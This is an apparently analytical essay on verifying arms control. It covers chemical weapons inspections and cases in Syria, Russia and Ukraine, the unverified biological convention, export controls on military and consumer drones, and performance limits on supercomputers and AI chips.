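No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government's suspicions of cheating often come from spies or intercepted messages, and it may not want to reveal those sources. An inspection that found nothing would help the accused state, which could also demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure that, and the threat weakens with each year that governments make accusations without requesting an inspection.

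### Why chemical companies agreed

Many chemical companies came to support inspections during the 1980s, even though inspections could expose their trade secrets. The change came after it emerged that Western firms had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons programme. Iraq used the weapons against Iranian troops and, at Halabja in 1988, against Kurdish civilians. Companies wanted to distance themselves from that trade. They could also see that a treaty was coming and preferred to help write the rules. Industry representatives from many countries met officials in Canberra in 1989 and publicly backed a ban.

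Trial inspections answered many of the practical objections. From late 1988, more than a dozen governments, including the American, Soviet and British, rehearsed inspections at chemical plants on their own territory and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. Officials and company staff tested how much notice a plant needed, which records were useful and what information had to be kept from inspectors. They found that inspectors could check a declaration without learning process details, though plants that made many products were harder to check. The governments mostly tested sites with cooperative managers, so the trials revealed little about how a determined cheat would behave.

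Companies also had a financial reason to support the treaty, because members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside it. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the main American chemical trade association backed the treaty and estimated that staying out could cost the industry $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. Congress then passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. The treaty allows neither, so even a state that had championed inspections kept ways to limit them.

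### Syria, Novichok and Ukraine

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, while the United States was threatening air strikes. It declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which the OPCW helped to remove and destroy. From 2014, Syrian helicopters dropped cylinders of chlorine on opposition areas. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules because water companies and factories use so much of it. Syria therefore did not have to declare its supplies, but the attacks were still illegal under the purpose test.

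Establishing who was responsible took years. OPCW fact-finders could say whether someone had used a chemical, but had no authority to say who. A joint team with the UN blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, but its work ended after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. In June 2018, OPCW members voted, over Russian opposition, to let the organisation identify perpetrators. Its investigators used laboratory results, witness interviews, flight data and damage to gas cylinders. In 2023 they concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. Their fifth report appeared in January 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

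Syria had also hidden part of its programme. Over 11 years, inspectors found gaps and inconsistencies in its declaration and never certified it as complete, according to the OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026). They learned much more after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have been part of the programme and that its teams had visited 20 since March 2025. The new authorities also gave them 34 boxes of documents, totalling more than 50,000 pages.

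The head of the OPCW (2025) said that Syria's old government had tried "continuously, but unsuccessfully" to mislead his staff. But the deception partly succeeded. The inspectors knew that the declaration was false, but they could not find everything it left out until the government fell. The OPCW imposed only a small penalty on Syria for gassing civilians. Its members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 and restored them on 9 July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports. Abdulghany (2026) notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 67 states sponsored the decision to restore them.

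Russia is a harder case for inspectors because it had apparently complied. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock of about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, someone put a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents, on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

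OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the substance but did not say where it came from. British police traced the suspects through cameras and travel records, and the government identified them as Russian military intelligence officers. In 2020, laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok in the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW confirmed it. Journalists then used leaked phone and flight records to identify a team from Russia's security service that had followed him. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, but an assassin needs so little of the poison that no material balance would reveal it.

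In Ukraine, Russian troops have used chemicals on the battlefield. An OPCW team sent at Ukraine's request in 2024 received samples that Ukraine had collected in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Two laboratories found that the samples contained CS, a tear gas that police may use but that the treaty forbids as a method of warfare. The results did not show who had used it. According to a press report in IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025), Dutch military intelligence said in July 2025 that it had confirmed Russian use of chloropicrin, a choking agent that can kill in enclosed spaces. Chloropicrin is also sold commercially as a soil fumigant. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

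No one has publicly traced the weapon in any of these cases to a commercial plant that inspectors had cleared. The violators were governments that hid stocks, made small amounts in secret or misused common chemicals. Routine inspections make it harder to divert a factory's output on a large scale, but they do not protect against a government that keeps a separate secret programme. Identifying such a government has depended on investigators, spies and journalists, with the laboratories supplying part of the evidence.

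### The biological treaty that stayed unverified

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons by purpose in much the same way, and Vaynman and Volpe score biological technology like chemical technology. But the convention has no inspectorate. After the extent of the secret Soviet programme became known, members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol with declarations, routine visits to facilities and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the nearly finished text in July 2001.

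American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because equipment for growing dangerous germs is common in legitimate laboratories and breweries. They also said that visits could expose trade secrets and research on defences against biological attack, and that the protocol could weaken export controls. American drug companies feared the theft of their production strains, the microbes they had bred to make medicines, because a visitor could in principle carry away a few cells on a swab and grow them elsewhere. They also worried that an inconclusive visit would leave the public thinking they made germ weapons.

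Supporters replied that the draft let the host control access during routine visits and barred inspectors from taking samples without consent. Drug firms already admitted government safety inspectors, and chemical inspections had been running for four years without ruining any company's business. Supporters also argued that the protocol only needed to make cheating riskier, not catch every violation. These arguments are good on trade secrets but weaker on detection, because the limits that protected companies also reduced what inspectors could find.

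Biology is harder to inspect mainly because germs multiply. A military-scale chemical weapons programme needs tonnes of ingredients, while a biological one can start from a vial and destroy its stock after a test, so nobody can draw up a useful material balance for it. The United States also had secrets, and in September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American officials had built a small germ plant from commercial parts to see whether others could.

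Wan and colleagues write that the major powers that blocked the protocol are the same ones that now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. The comparison is fair for the United States, the only government to reject the whole text, though others had objected to parts of it.

Talks resumed after members created a working group in 2022. Its mandate includes verification and possible binding measures, and the diplomat who chaired that year's conference said "no issue would be off the table" (IDSA, 2024). In December 2024, the group failed to reach consensus even on new advisory bodies for science and cooperation. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he gave few details. The group had still not agreed on a verification system by the end of that year.

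### From chemical plants to AI-enabled weapons

A purpose test would help most where a treaty has to separate military drones from civilian ones. A government could hardly claim that 50,000 drones with explosive charges were for surveying crops. The test would help much less in separating autonomous weapons from remotely piloted ones, since both are for fighting. The expert group in Geneva instead chose a definition based on capability, which is closer to a list of forbidden substances than to the chemical treaty's purpose-based main rule.

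Declarations would transfer more easily. Drone makers could report how many airframes they produce, with thresholds that exempt hobbyists and small workshops. If a factory built 10,000 and its records showed 9,000 delivered, 800 in stock and 100 scrapped, inspectors would ask about the other 100. Inspectors can account for a chemical such as thiodiglycol in the same way, but not for germ cultures or targeting software, which can be reproduced without using up the original.

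Under managed access, a manufacturer could cover other products, or inspectors could pick a few drones at random. It would be harder to find an equivalent of the blinded analyser, which checks one point of compliance and reveals nothing else. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that existing treaties rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. They think AI has no comparable method, because research into how neural networks work does not yet produce conclusive results that all experts would accept. Their comparison is mainly with nuclear treaties. Their objection applies to a drone's software, but inspectors can still count airframes and explosive charges.

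Delay also harms a chemical inspection less than an inspection of autonomous weapons. Traces of a nerve agent can stay in pipes and soil long after someone has cleaned the plant, so a challenge inspection can still succeed after a delay of several days. In that time, an army could replace the software on thousands of drones. It could also move production, since workers can assemble small drones in rented rooms without the reactors and waste treatment that tie a chemical plant to its site.

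The largest difference may be how much armies want the weapon. By the time states signed the chemical treaty in 1993, the major powers' soldiers had masks and protective suits, and gas offered them little that explosives did not. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Negotiators were therefore designing inspections for a weapon that its main owners were already giving up. Armies want drones, however. Even where Russia has used gas in Ukraine, it has done so, by the Dutch account, to drive soldiers out of their trenches so that drones and artillery can kill them.

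## Commercial drones: controlling aircraft and parts sold worldwide

Governments began to control drone exports long before consumer drones went on sale. In 1987 the United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. They included uncrewed aircraft because those could carry a warhead too. The MTCR now has 35 members, and each applies the common guidelines through its own export law.

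According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), members of the regime should export Category I drones only on "rare occasions". These are drones that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. Members have more freedom to approve sales of Category II drones, which include any others that can fly 300 kilometres, whatever they carry.

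The drones armies now use in the largest numbers are far smaller. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. The figures below are approximate, and those for the Shahed are outside estimates.

| Aircraft | Range | Load | Position under the MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper (United States) | 1,850 km | 1,700 kg | Category I |
| Shahed-136 (Iran) | Up to 2,000 km | 50 kg | Category II |
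| FPV attack drone | 10–20 km | 1–3 kg | Normally outside both |
| DJI Mavic 3 Pro, a camera drone | 28 km | A small grenade | Normally outside both |

A Mavic would need more than ten times its range and over a thousand times its load to reach Category I.

### How the United States reread the rule

The MTCR mattered most for large armed drones like the Reaper. For years it was one of the main reasons Washington sold them only to its closest allies. According to Schoernig and Sauer (2025) in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, China, which is not a member, then sold its own drones around the world, and Turkey built a drone industry after failing to get American models.

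In 2017 the United States began asking the other members to relax the guidelines for drones. Two years of talks produced no agreement, so in July 2020 President Trump relaxed them unilaterally (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones*). The United States would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres an hour. Most missiles fly faster than that, but the Predator, the Reaper and the much larger Global Hawk do not. The Biden administration kept the policy.

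In September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review requests for large drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. This could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers, according to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025). An American official said the United States aimed to become the leading supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. In July 2026 the Commerce Department also lifted its limits on support for the United Arab Emirates' drone programmes, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Ticaret Bakanlığı BAE'ye yönelik ihracat kontrollerini hafifletiyor*.

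The written guidelines have not changed, but Washington has interpreted them more loosely each time. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could make it easier to relax it for ballistic and cruise missiles. Some analysts would welcome looser rules for missiles. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for "more radical reform" and argues that supplying chosen partners with faster and more lethal American missiles and drones would help security.

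The MTCR includes one element of verification. Before buying a Category I drone, a government must promise not to pass it on without the supplier's consent, and American officials check how some buyers use what they bought. But each promise covers only that supplier's goods, so a government that makes its own drones or buys them from a less strict supplier makes no such promise.

### Lighter rules for small drones

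The United States controls smaller civilian drones separately, mainly by how long they can fly. In January 2026 it dropped the licence requirement for exporting drones with less than an hour's flight time to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, cited "broad foreign availability" in *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026). It expected the change to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year, so American firms were probably exporting few such drones under licence.

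In August 2026 the bureau raised the flight-time limit to three hours. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, American firms can now send a drone to most countries without a licence if it stays under that limit and flies less than 300 kilometres. The bureau kept its restrictions on military buyers. It also kept its tighter controls on drones with advanced thermal cameras or navigation equipment, because a buyer could take those parts off a cheap drone.

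A drone also counts as military if its maker adds even one feature for a military customer that civilian versions would not have. This is a reasonable test of what the manufacturer did, but it does not cover an ordinary camera drone that somebody fits with a grenade after delivery.

### The Islamic State's hobby drones

The Islamic State did this in Iraq and Syria. In October 2016 it killed two Kurdish soldiers with a bomb hidden in a drone they were examining. Within months its fighters were dropping grenades from small four-rotor drones, using a plastic tube and a small motor that opened the release. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) puts the peak, in spring 2017, at between 60 and more than 100 attacks a month. The bombs killed more than a dozen people, by military officials' estimate, and injured many more.

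The Islamic State bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers made some of the purchases through technology firms they set up in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. On one day in March 2015, one of them placed 12 orders with a single company for the same batch of drone parts, worth more than $16,000. He had the parts sent to Sanliurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that the group held. The purchases appear to have been legal.

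A few orders did fail. Turkish authorities held a shipment of ten flight computers for rockets and returned it to the seller. Another company cancelled an order for surveillance detectors under a rule meant to stop credit fraud, because the delivery address did not match the buyer's PayPal account.

Investigators had more success after the drones had crashed. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, used serial numbers to follow nine of the drones back to their sellers. An Indian website had sold one of them in August 2016. Somebody activated it in November, apparently in Britain, although software can disguise a user's location. It turned up soon afterwards in Tal Afar, Iraq.

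This kind of record could help a treaty inspector. A factory-made drone has a serial number, a first buyer and often an activation date on the manufacturer's computers, but a drone that soldiers assemble from loose parts has none of these.

Other armed groups have followed. They have used drones in at least nine African countries, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*.

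### Mass production in Ukraine

Ukraine built a drone industry on the same components. Its defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, and in March 2025 it said it planned to buy about 4.5 million that year. Neither figure includes drones that volunteers build or that army units buy for themselves. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in September 2025 that Russia was making about 2,700 long-range Shahed-type drones a month.

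A country receiving 4.5 million new drones a year would get more than 12,000 a day. If a treaty capped its stock at 100,000, the country could replace the whole stock in about eight days, so an inspector's count would be out of date almost immediately. A government would have less reason to build so many in peacetime, and large deliveries would be easier to notice. But the workshops could restart quickly, and many of their parts come from makers of hobby aircraft.

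Outsiders already find it hard to count much larger military drones. Schoernig and Sauer estimate that more than 100 countries have military drones and that about 40 had armed ones in the early 2020s. They say several projects tracking them have stopped operating.

### No-fly software

The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones, about 90% by one estimate. In 2013 it began programming them to stay out of places such as airports. The drone found its position by satellite navigation and compared it with a stored map of forbidden zones. It would not take off inside a zone. If it flew to the edge of one, it slowed down and hovered, and if it got inside, it landed. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* describes these steps.

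In late February 2017, DJI quietly added large parts of Iraq and Syria to its map of no-fly zones, as Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017) reports. Islamic State drone attacks peaked that spring, after the new zones appeared. By September, observers reported only seven sightings of the group's drones in a month. By then, the group had lost Mosul, and the United States and its partners had been attacking its drone engineers, pilots and workshops. The software may have contributed to the decline, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the military campaign.

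The group reportedly got round the zones by changing the drone's software or by covering its satellite receiver with aluminium. The aluminium was meant to stop the drone from detecting its location, but Rassler was unsure whether it worked. A drone also received new zones only when its owner connected it to the internet, and the group's homemade aircraft had no software to enforce them. During the war in Ukraine, Russian programmers distributed modified software for DJI drones that removed the limits.

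DJI has since removed most of the blocking, in the European Union in 2024 and in the United States in January 2025. Pilots now get a warning but can still fly. DJI says the system was always meant to educate pilots, not to enforce rules, and points out that regulators had over a decade to make it compulsory and chose not to. But the system had prevented drones from taking off, which goes beyond education. Still, it was designed for careless hobbyists, who have no reason to wrap a drone in foil to get around it.

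### DJI leaves Russia and Ukraine

In March 2022, Ukraine asked DJI to ground the drones that Russian forces were using. On 26 April, the company suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine. Its statement (DJI, 2022) mentioned only a review of "compliance requirements in various jurisdictions". A spokesperson told reporters that these requirements included China's export control law, according to Caixin's *Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine* (2022).

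DJI drones kept reaching the war after the company suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine. The Mavic 3 Pro, which Hunterbrook describes as heavily used in Ukraine for reconnaissance and bombing, went on sale in April 2023, a year after the suspension, so none came through DJI's own sales staff in the two countries. Volunteers and dealers bought them elsewhere and carried or posted them in.

Although the suspension applied equally to both armies, Chinese trading companies sent at least $14.5 million of drones directly to Russia in the first half of 2023 and just over $200,000 directly to Ukraine, according to customs data examined by The New York Times. These figures leave out the drones Ukraine got through intermediaries in Europe, which were most of its supply. They therefore show that Ukraine's supply routes were longer, but are a poor measure of how many drones it received.

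### China's export controls

China's government introduced its first broad controls on drone exports on 1 September 2023. Exporters needed licences for some drones and for certain engines, infrared cameras and radios, and they could not sell any civilian drone that they knew was for military use. A year later the government dropped the temporary licence requirement for some consumer models but kept the military ban.

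Both sides still obtained drones in bulk under these rules, as Ukraine's purchases show, but the rules let China make buying them harder for one side than the other. In May 2025 President Zelensky said that China had stopped selling Mavics to Ukraine but was still selling them to Russia. China denied taking sides.

The clearest example of delay comes from Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which China sanctioned in October 2024 after it had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio immediately lost its battery supplier, rationed customers to one battery per drone, and expected to wait until the following spring for new suppliers. The company survived and the sanctions did not ground the drones it had already sold, but a shortage of several months would matter a great deal to an army at war.

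On 5 August 2026 China began reviewing case by case all exports of listed drones, parts and related technology to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). The commerce ministry cited national security and non-proliferation. An AFP report carried in Moldova Suverană's *China anunță reguli mai stricte privind exportul de drone cu dublă utilizare* describes the measure as a response to American trade sanctions.

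New general rules followed on 18 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for drones that fly for three hours or more, for autopilots made specially for drones, and for radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. For drones that fly between 30 minutes and three hours and can handle strong gusts, exporters need only fill in a form and get a certificate before each shipment, according to Chen (2026), *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*.

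China and the United States settled on the same three-hour limit within about two months of each other, and both gave advances in technology as the reason. Unlike the United States, China still collects a form for many of the smaller drones. Most of these drones are made in China, so Beijing may soon have the best records of who buys them. Those records would be very useful to a treaty inspectorate if China were willing to share them.

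### Western chips in Russian drones

Western governments have tried to keep electronic parts out of Russia's drones and missiles. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan maintain a common list of high-priority goods, which had 50 customs codes by February 2024. The top group has four codes, all for integrated circuits. Investigators helped compile the list by opening weapons that had fallen in Ukraine and recording what was inside.

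In 2022, Conflict Armament Research examined Iranian drones that Russia had used, including Shaheds. It found parts from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories, and 82% of the parts carried the names of US-based companies. Iran had by then been under American sanctions for decades. The markings identify the company that designed or sold a chip, but they do not show that it broke any rule, because it may have had the chip made in Asia and sold it to a distributor years earlier.

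Most of these parts are ordinary. The same kinds of processors and satellite receivers go into cars, farm machinery and household appliances, and the processors are too slow to fall under the export limits on advanced AI chips. A distributor in Hong Kong can order ten thousand of these parts without anyone asking why.

The controls reduced the trade by less than the governments that imposed them had hoped. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of high-priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the full sanctions. But the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies found that Chinese exporters raised prices for goods under Western export controls by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for everyone else.

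A buyer that spends 10% less at prices 87% higher gets roughly half as many goods. This shows that import values alone can make controls look weaker than they are, but it isn't an estimate of Russia's losses, because the two studies cover different goods and years. For drones, the extra cost probably changed little, because the chips are a small part of the price of a weapon that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

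Russia has also switched suppliers. In July 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that all the parts in a new Russian decoy drone, shaped like a Shahed, came from China. Nearly half were from one company, CUAV Technology, which had said in 2022 that it would restrict sales to both Russia and Ukraine. The drone is simple, so it does not prove that Russia could replace every Western part in a missile. But Russia now depends less on the parts on the Western control list to build cheap drones.

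### Building drones without China

China appears to hold a chokepoint in small drones and their parts, but Western governments cannot use it because China has its own aims and has used the chokepoint against an American company. Those governments have spent 2025 and 2026 trying to end their dependence on Chinese supply.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered measures to expand American drone production. In December the US communications regulator stopped approving new foreign-made models, though existing ones stayed on sale. In August 2026 the president imposed tariffs of 100% on imported drones weighing 25 kilograms or more and 25% on smaller ones and components. The rate is 15% for imports from the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland, and 10% for those from Britain, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). The tariff order also allows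 for a programme to encourage investment in American factories.

For now, the tariffs raise costs for American drone makers that still import parts. They may eventually create a domestic industry, but the Skydio episode suggests that replacing even one component takes months. Motors are harder to replace than batteries because they need powerful magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. A company that winds its own motors in Ohio can still depend on Chinese magnets.

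Ukraine has made faster progress under greater pressure. In March 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones, about two hours' supply at the rate the ministry planned for that year. Vyriy said the drones used only Ukrainian-made components, although the chips on the circuit boards still came from abroad.

CPM Defence Network notes that some European buyers also fear interference with American drones, as well as Chinese ones, and are trying to remove both from their stocks. If each bloc builds its own supply chain, more factories will make motors, flight controllers and cameras. That would protect armies from a Chinese embargo, but any future export controls would need the cooperation of more suppliers, and treaty inspectors would have more sites to visit.

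### Agreements on small drones

No arms control treaty limits how many small drones a state may own. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which has more than 110 parties, regulates international transfers of weapons such as combat aircraft and tanks but does not limit how many a state may own.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia later argued that this definition included long-range American armed drones. The United States replied that a drone is not a missile, although it had accepted the same rules for both under the MTCR. The two governments never settled the question, and the treaty ended in 2019.

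At least one ceasefire has limited the use of small drones. In July 2020 the parties to the fighting in eastern Ukraine agreed to ban flights by all their aircraft, including drones, near the front line. Monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe were already there with their own cameras and drones. Any other drone in the air was a violation, so the monitors did not have to inspect depots or software.

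The monitors kept recording such drones, though jamming and gunfire repeatedly interfered with their own drones. They could detect violations of the ban but had no power to stop them. Their mission closed in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion.

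## Computers and AI chips: controls set by performance

The United States controls exports of computers and chips mainly by their speed. The chips that companies use to build large AI models need an export licence for China and many other countries, but the ordinary processors in Russian drones are too slow to be covered by the limits on advanced chips. American officials have set speed thresholds since the 1980s, and ordinary computers have repeatedly exceeded them.

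### The supercomputer limits

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. This became unworkable once factories around the world were making millions of personal computers. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first models, such as IBM's PC-XT. It kept its controls on supercomputers, which only a few American and Japanese companies made. The American and Japanese governments had agreed in 1984 to coordinate supercomputer exports, and at first they listed about ten machines by name. From 1991 they used a performance threshold instead (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995).

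The limit was set by a computer's theoretical peak speed, measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Some foreign buyers could have a machine above the limit only if they accepted safeguards, which might include 24-hour surveillance, software that recorded the computer's activity, and restrictions on who could use it. These safeguards let the supplier check how a buyer used the machine, which most export controls do not attempt, but they also annoyed buyers. India's weather bureau received an American Cray supercomputer in 1986 under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian engineers then built their own machines from processors on open sale, and by 1992 they had one with a peak of 1.5 billion operations a second.

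McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) records how the American limit rose. The figures from 1996 are for a group of countries that included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, and the later dates are announcement dates.

| Year | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) |
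| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992. The 2002 increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 of these chips scored exactly 190,000. Congress's auditors found that the government had been setting limits by what was widely available, without working out which military uses it needed to prevent at each level.

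Checks on buyers did not make up for this. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same city. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold an American computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, though the United States got it back that year. China allowed no American inspections of exported computers until 1998. By January 2002 the United States had a backlog of about 700 of these inspections, some for computers that no longer needed a licence.

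### When a limit can work

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart wrote their study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, which wanted a better basis for setting the performance limit. They argued that a sensible limit has to lie between the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot realistically control and the lowest speed at which a computer can do an important military task. Once ordinary computers are fast enough for the task, no limit makes sense, because any limit low enough to prevent the task would cover machines that the buyer can get anyway.

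The researchers judged a computer's "controllability" by six properties. A small computer is easier to move than one that needs its own cooling plant. An old model is likely to have been resold, so its maker may not know where it is. If owners can add processors themselves, they can buy a small legal machine and turn it into a large one. Tracking also gets harder as more machines are sold, and companies told the researchers that it became impractical somewhere between 200 and several thousand. When dealers sell the machines, no single company has a full record. Finally, a low starting price widens the market, especially below about half a million dollars, which many university departments could spend without special approval. Goodman and Wolcott had already discussed the idea with Russian scientists in 1992, in a paper published as Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) in *High-Performance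 Computing*. One co-author of that paper headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16.

In mid-1995, *Building on the Basics* put the lowest workable limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, about three times the legal limit. Some weapons research needed 7,000, and some military operations, including battlefield surveillance, needed 10,000. That left a narrow range for a workable limit, and the paper predicted that ordinary computers would reach 7,500 by 1997 at the latest. The speed needed for a given task stays the same while ordinary computers get faster, so the policy could last only if new military tasks kept appearing that needed much more computing. The paper conjectured that ordinary machines could already do most military work, or would be able to by 2000. Engineers had designed the F-22 stealth fighter, for example, on a computer of 958 MTOPS.

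Buyers could also use free software to connect many small computers into a cluster. Clusters worked well on tasks that divide into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but poorly on tasks in which the processors constantly exchange data, such as weather forecasting.

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced MTOPS with a measure that counted only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long. The United States adopted its own version in April 2006. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that including shorter numbers complicated the calculation "with no offsetting benefit to national security". The new measure suited the scientific supercomputers of the time. But AI chips later gained much of their speed by using 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the next set of limits had to count shorter numbers again.

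### AI chips since October 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's military modernisation and its policy of "military-civil fusion", under which companies share technology with the armed forces. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argued in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that this policy made it impossible to aim controls only at the Chinese military. The United States therefore restricted exports to civilian buyers too.

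The 2022 limit combined a chip's processing speed with the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with versions for China that had slower connections. Manufacturers could also understate the connection speed or let customers adjust it after the sale, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, and buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the bureau replaced the connection test with one for performance density, the processing score divided by the area of the chip, so that companies could not avoid the limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one.

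Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its processing score was about half the permitted limit, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. The United States began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to grant them. It has since adopted a policy of licensing the H200 for China too. The H200 has the same processing score as Nvidia's H100 and more memory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that these sales give China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have and help it build better models.

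The Biden administration had planned a much wider system. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and a control on the trained parameters of some closed AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, but the limits on the chips themselves remain.

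### Few factories, many buyers

The American government can restrict these chips because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs its chips but has no factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells those machines. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer.

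These chokepoints depend on other governments. The American rules of December 2024 exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted similar controls, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes. They have also not stopped Chinese production. In September 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at about 14 nanometres. (A smaller number means a more advanced process.)

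A chokepoint in production does not guarantee control over the finished product. In 1995 nearly all the processors in fast computers were American designs, but Goodman and colleagues still classed many of those computers as uncontrollable because dealers sold them by the thousand. AI chips for data centres are easier to track than desktop computers because they are expensive and most go to large customers. A big data centre also needs a building and a power supply that are hard to hide, although a single chip fits in a suitcase.

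### The H100 and a robot's computer

The rules score a chip by its total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence. So do some slower chips with a high performance density, mostly those designed or marketed for data centres.

The H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia also sells modules for robots, each with a processor and memory on a board about the size of a bank card. It advertises the Jetson AGX Orin at 275 trillion operations a second, but that figure includes a twofold speedup from a shortcut that skips zeros. Without the shortcut, the Orin does about 138 trillion and scores roughly 1,100.

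Suppose a drone looks for tanks in 30 camera images a second, using a model that needs 30 billion operations per image. That requires 0.9 trillion operations a second.

| | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | Score |
|---|---|---|
| H100 data-centre chip | 1,979 | 15,800 |
| Jetson Thor robot module (2025) | 517 | 4,100 |
| Jetson AGX Orin robot module | 138 | 1,100 |
| Tank recognition in this example | 0.9 | 7 |

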